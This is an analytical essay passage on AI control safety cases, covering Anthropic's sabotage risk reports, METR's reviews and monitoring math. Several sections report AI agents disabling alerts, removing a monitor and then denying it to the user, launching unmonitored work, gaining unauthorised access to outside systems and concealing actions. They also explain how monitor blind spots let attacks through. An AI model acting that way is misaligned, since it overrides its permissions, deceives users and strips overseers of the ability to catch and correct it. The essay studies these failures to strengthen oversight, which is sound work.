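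Balesni and colleagues suggest regular simulated attacks to keep reviewers alert and show whether their performance is slipping. If reviewers missed 5% of attacks, they would have about a 95% chance of missing at least one of 60 simulated attacks in a month. At the original miss rate of 0.5%, that chance would still be about a quarter, so a single miss is a reason to run more simulated attacks before drawing conclusions. At 500 cases a day, 60 extra a month would hardly add to the workload. The simulated attacks have to look like real cases, or reviewers may learn to be careful only with simulated ones.

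The model and the software around it also have to stay the same. OpenAI calls this software the harness. It includes the prompts, tools and memory that let a model carry out a long task. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when its harness preserved important details as the record of its work grew. In AISI's tests, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest budget. A company could make its agent considerably more capable without changing the model. A safety case that names only the model version would not cover such changes, so it should also specify the tools and the token budget.

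Balesni and colleagues say that security must match the interest of likely attackers, who range from human and AI insiders to national governments. That interest grows as systems become more capable, so a company that gives its agent better tools halfway through the year may need stronger security as well as a new control evaluation.

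## How published risk reports handle trust and access

The published documents closest to a control safety case are Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company estimates how likely its own models are to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic's policy commits it to writing an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model passes a capability threshold. In October 2025, before any model had reached that threshold, the company published a practice version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no other leading developer that had produced such a document.

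They called it a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they were arguing for a preset level of risk, when they were only describing the risk as they saw it. The judge in the data-poisoning example could accept or reject a specific figure, 0.75%. A conclusion that the risk is "very low" is harder to test, because nobody can say how badly a monitor would have to perform to change it.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

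The pilot mainly covers Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when drafting began. Bowman and colleagues judged the risk of sabotage to be very low but not completely negligible. They considered nine routes to catastrophe, including hidden weaknesses in code, unauthorised copies of the model running inside the company, and poisoned training data for future models. Balesni and colleagues chose the last of these threats for their example.

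Three general claims support the conclusion. The first is that Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work. The second is that it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. The third is that it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations. The first two are inability arguments and the third is a trustworthiness argument. Safeguards such as monitoring add protection, but they partly depend on the second claim, since monitoring reveals less about a model that can disguise what it is doing. Anthropic (2025) described the evidence as strongly reassuring about routes that require long, highly reliable work without detection, and less reassuring about others.

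Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal review by its own stress-testing team, samples of data from its alignment tests, and answers to questions in writing and in interviews. This access did not include a contest between a red team and the safeguards. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and received evidence that it could not publish. METR considered running the monitors on its own collection of misbehaving agents' transcripts, but decided against it because those behaviours did not closely match the ones the monitors were designed to detect. It recommended testing the monitors on incidents that people had found or on "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave. The published case therefore lacked the red team's success rate, which is the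 main measurement in a control safety case.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned thoughts, which could teach it to stop writing them down. This was one of the case's main assumptions, because both the second claim and the monitoring depend on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had hoped to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by publication.

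METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that the second claim is about complex tasks, whereas hiding a goal might be simple. A model could learn during reinforcement learning never to mention certain thoughts, without planning to conceal them. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4 and did not think it created a significant risk of sabotage, partly because the model was weak in other ways.

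METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 was not capable enough to poison data or sabotage safety research, because Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions required. METR pointed out that the difficulty probably depends on the company's precautions, and that existing models might be capable of sabotage if there were none. So the inability argument for these two routes relied on a control argument that Anthropic had not set out.

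### Claude Opus 4.6 and the incident nobody had found

Anthropic shared its next report, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, with METR in February 2026. The report also makes three main claims, but they rely more on alignment evidence. The first draws on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and how hard researchers had found it to make subtly misaligned models on purpose. The second is that an alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals. The third is that the model could not have undermined that assessment, partly because it was still unreliable at complex tasks.

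Control again had a supporting role. According to Upstox, an Indian broker that also publishes news, Anthropic relied on internal monitoring, automated audits, security controls and human oversight, but acknowledged that it did not monitor outside customers' use of the model specifically for sabotage. For that use, the case had to depend almost entirely on the model's limited capabilities and good behaviour.

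METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR (2026) also drew on its own measurements of the model's abilities, including preliminary results from unreleased tests.

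A few weeks without an incident, like a run of passed honeypots, are weak evidence that a model is not a patient schemer, and they count only if people would have noticed an incident. In January 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. Anthropic did not identify the incident until August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three similar incidents but missed this one. The company came across the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR.

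The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet, so it was not necessarily scheming. The incident happened in testing and therefore doesn't contradict METR's remark about public use. But a real break-in had already gone unnoticed when METR reviewed the model.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Using Claude as the reviewer is reasonable when the concern is accidents, but a developer worried that Claude models are scheming would need separate evidence that the reviewing model was reporting honestly.

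When Anthropic assessed its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it still rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than before. The company had seen that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively concealed what they were doing. Anthropic hoped to extend its internal monitoring to more of the model's use.

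### The August 2026 risk model

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's 186-page report covers the situation up to mid-July. Its misalignment analysis focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable internal model.

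Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is much more formal than the two earlier ones. It divides the total risk into misalignment that arises by itself and acts through one of eight listed pathways, misalignment that arises by itself and acts in some other way, and misalignment that a person or an AI has deliberately engineered. Most of the analysis concerns the eight pathways, which are close to the nine in the pilot. For these, Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it has already seen from severe misalignment it has not discovered. Undiscovered misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only on particular ones. The risk from each type is a product of three factors:

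risk = P(the misalignment exists) × expected harm if nothing stops it × P(nothing stops it)

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if nothing stops it | Chance that nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No level given | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
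| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with the harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with the chance (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

The last column gives the control argument. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic considers the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. It treats this as the worst case and relies more on the misalignment being very improbable. A monitor built on a similar model might well be misaligned in the same way, which would make a stronger claim about the safeguards hard to defend.

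The control argument carries more weight for the other two types. For harm inside the company that can still be reversed, Claim 5 depends on a chain of four steps. A misaligned model would probably try more than once, many of its attempts would happen where monitors are watching, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then prevent the catastrophe. If monitoring covers a share *c* of the model's activity and catches a share *d* of the attempts it covers, the chance of catching at least one of *n* independent attempts is

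1 − (1 − *cd*)^*n*

With invented figures of 80% for coverage and 50% for detection, the chance of catching the model is 40% if it makes one attempt and more than 99% if it makes ten. A mediocre monitor can therefore be good enough against a model that keeps trying. The argument is much weaker if all the attempts go through the same blind spot, because they would fail or succeed together. It also doesn't work when one successful attempt does permanent harm, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic deals with that kind of harm separately, and makes another argument about models that deliberately do poor safety research, which leaves no single suspicious action to catch.

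Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, supports much of the rest of the argument. A covert capability is an ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain a model. Anthropic can treat not having seen severe misalignment as evidence that there is none if models lack such abilities, but it is much weaker evidence if they have them.

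For Claim 3, Anthropic gives four arguments that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models, the training that Mythos 5 and Model 2 received, and its alignment assessment. It rates the arguments from the experiments and the training as making such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", so its overall conclusion depends on combining all four. It also became less sure of the argument from the experiments after OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to, an incident that ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also mentions.

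Suppose, using invented figures, that the evidence behind each of the four arguments would look reassuring 30% of the time even if the model were pervasively misaligned. If the arguments are independent, all four would look reassuring only 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that one in ten such models has strong covert capabilities and can make all four look reassuring. If each argument still looks reassuring 30% of the time overall, all four would look reassuring about 10% of the time, roughly twelve times as often. Four arguments therefore add little protection against a model that can defeat them all in the same way.

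Anthropic lists this among its main limitations, along with sudden changes in larger models, models recognising tests more often than it believes, and context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find than it expects. Claims 7 and 8 cover what the eight pathways leave out. Claim 7 is that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. It has the same weakness as the claim, in the data-poisoning example, that the red team missed no better strategy. Claim 8 is that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk, because it would be hard to plant undetected and few people would have a motive.

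The eight claims do not include one that the monitoring models are loyal. Anthropic describes its monitoring in an appendix, which covers measures that can block an action in advance and evaluations of the automated checks that run after a model has acted. Such evaluations can establish how often a monitor recognises harm when it is trying to, and so measure *m* in the earlier calculation, the share of attacks an honest monitor would miss. Only the claims about covert capabilities and alignment address *s*, the chance that the monitor sides with the agent.

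Anthropic also asked Claude to review the risk assessment. Any flaws Claude finds are more informative than its approval, as is also true when an untrusted model is used for red teaming.

### Why METR agreed and was still not satisfied

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and did not have the employee-like access that the company had since promised to outside evaluators.

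Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They judged the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Two people can therefore agree that the risk is low now but disagree about what would keep it low next year.

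The capability argument was much weaker by then. The pilot relied on Opus 4 being unable to work reliably on its own for more than tens of minutes. By June 2026, METR (2026) was reporting that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take a person weeks. Completing long tasks openly is a different ability from carrying out sabotage in secret, but a reviewer who relies mainly on limited capability has to repeat the assessment for every stronger model and needs other evidence ready for when the argument fails.

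The review's finding about monitoring depended on examples that Anthropic had left out of the published version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the pilot, the redactions had mainly affected METR's view of how much more capable the new models were, and METR thought them justified. This time the missing material concerned the safeguards themselves and was unfavourable. Even a careful reader of the public version alone would have trusted the monitoring too much. That reader can learn from METR's remark that the monitoring deserves less trust, but not how much less.

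The public version also contains signs of gaps in coverage. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) lists a case in which agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, and mentions considerable grading pressure on models' written reasoning, the same problem METR's questions had uncovered in 2025. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, points to an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to prevent misuse related to chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. That classifier deals with human misuse, but the gap shows that a safeguard can stop covering something for most of a year without anyone realising. When that happens, *c* in the formula for repeated attempts is lower than the company thinks.

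### What METR measured at four companies

METR obtained broader access for a pilot study. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", running without the company's permission or control. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence about their controls. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report.

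METR organised the evidence by means (what agents can do), motive (why they might attempt something harmful) and opportunity (whether the company's controls would let them). These correspond to inability, trustworthiness and control arguments respectively. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, reports that agents plausibly had all three for a minimal rogue deployment but could not have made one highly robust. The evidence on motive included 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour. METR plotted incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded what the user wanted and how deceptive it was.

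In artificial scenarios, monitors caught more than 80% of attacks. To see what that means for a safety case, suppose that the automated monitoring in the data-poisoning example caught exactly 80% of attacks instead of 99%. With the same reviewers and the same rate of failed attacks, the risk would be

[20% + (80% × 0.5%)] × 50% = 10.2%

The judge accepted 0.75%, so a safety case would need either much better monitoring or strong evidence that the agent was unlikely to attack.

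The 80% catch rate comes from staged attacks. AISI found that a monitor's miss rate can depend heavily on how testers generate the attacks, so the true catch rate could be well above or below 80%. The staged scenario also involves a single attack, whereas in a months-long deployment an agent may try repeatedly and staff may respond slowly.

In METR's study, agents scored about 72% on a test of subversion, compared with about 90% for human experts. This suggests that expert red teams could still stand in for the agents of early 2026, at least for the skills tested. The test came before the cyber results that AISI reported in December, and would need repeating for the models in those results. The study also leaves out indirect ways of undermining human control. Anthropic's pathways include some of these, such as poor work on safety research, and they are among the hardest for a monitor to recognise.

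Google and OpenAI publish much of their own evidence in other forms. Google's framework report on Gemini 3 Pro compares the model's abilities with set thresholds, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests of misbehaviour and of the model's ability to evade monitors. This evidence is useful for a safety case, which also has to connect it to the controls in a particular deployment. Cotra (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*) thinks no company's public safety claims adequately cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

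METR later did work closer to a red team's. In October 2026, it announced that a pilot stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had uncovered several new vulnerabilities, as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports. Estimating how often a real model would exploit such flaws would also require a representative set of attacks and a rule for counting failures.

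### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

The same week, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents had weakened safety monitoring during ordinary engineering work. One agent stopped alerts from reaching staff. The other removed a monitor from a program it was updating, then told the user it had not. ABC News reports that in both cases the agent considered whether to keep the safeguard and took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

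For a control argument, an agent's motive matters less than the effect of its actions. Calculations like the one in the data-poisoning example estimate how often an attack gets through, assuming that the safeguards are fixed. But agents now write and maintain much of the software that the safeguards depend on, so they can change what is monitored as well as the behaviour that the monitors check. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes several other cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring turned off. OpenAI was still monitoring the agent, but not the work it launched.

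Suppose a monitor misses 1% of attacks wherever it runs, and agents have left 2% of the company's work unmonitored. If attacks are spread evenly, about 3% get past (2% + 98% × 1%), three times the measured rate. If an agent attacks only where it has removed the monitor, every attack gets past. A control evaluation that always leaves the monitor running would miss both problems, so the red team needs permission to interfere with the monitoring wherever the real agent could.

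The first incident also shows that detection does not guarantee a response. The monitor kept recording what it found, but no person received the alerts, so nobody was in a position to stop the agent. Someone counting only what the monitor flagged would still have recorded a success. Neither incident received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically. The company's 30-minute limit for handling top-priority alerts is therefore no evidence of how it would respond to cases like these.

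Anthropic's four-step chain for reversible harm also depends on both coverage and response, and a company can lose either one by making a change that looks like routine maintenance.

OpenAI has since updated an automated reviewer that checks its coding agents' actions, so that it detects and blocks attempts to disable this monitoring. According to Zorz, OpenAI also plans to require a monitoring safety case for every category of work and to automatically terminate any that falls short. This would extend safety cases to individual workloads inside a company. It would also raise the question of trust again, because the automated reviewer has to be reliable against the agents it reviews.

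### Secrecy against scrutiny

A developer has at least three reasons to withhold evidence about its safeguards. Publishing it could help people misuse the models, give competitors useful technical information, or teach future models how the safeguards work. Anthropic gave the first two as reasons for its redactions in the pilot, and METR accepted them. The third is specific to control, where the company most wants to keep the evidence from the model it is supervising.

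Some precautions reduce that danger. METR suggested removing discussions of scheming strategies from the data used to train models, and its 2025 review ends with a "canary", a unique string that helps developers find a document and exclude it. But a canary works only if developers filter for it, and it doesn't cover news articles that repeat the same facts. Filtering also doesn't help against an agent that can search the web or read internal documents while it works.

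Redactions for commercial secrecy may remove more evidence from a published report than redactions for safety. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Secrecy does the most harm with such evidence, because readers can take a measurement on trust more easily than a judgment about what an ambiguous result means.

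Cotra, who works on investigations at METR, argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could challenge the conclusions, and everyone could tell which evaluators do careful work. Cotra thinks companies' claims are too general to verify properly, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence about the risk before trying to audit safety cases.

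When readers can't see the evidence, they have to rely more on the reviewer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

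Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review and to redact any part of it. It did neither, although the review was unfavourable. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions in response to the company's comments. This is some evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic in practice. But a right to veto still makes published reviews less informative as a group, because readers can't know whether a company has blocked a harsher one.

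How much a developer needs to keep secret depends partly on what its red team knew. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of attacks by a red team that knows nothing about it and 6% by one that knows everything. If the safety case relies on the 2% figure, the developer has to show that the model will never learn how the monitor works, and each publication about the monitor makes that harder. If the deployment would be acceptable even at 6%, the developer can describe the monitor to outsiders without weakening the safety case, at least until someone finds a better attack.
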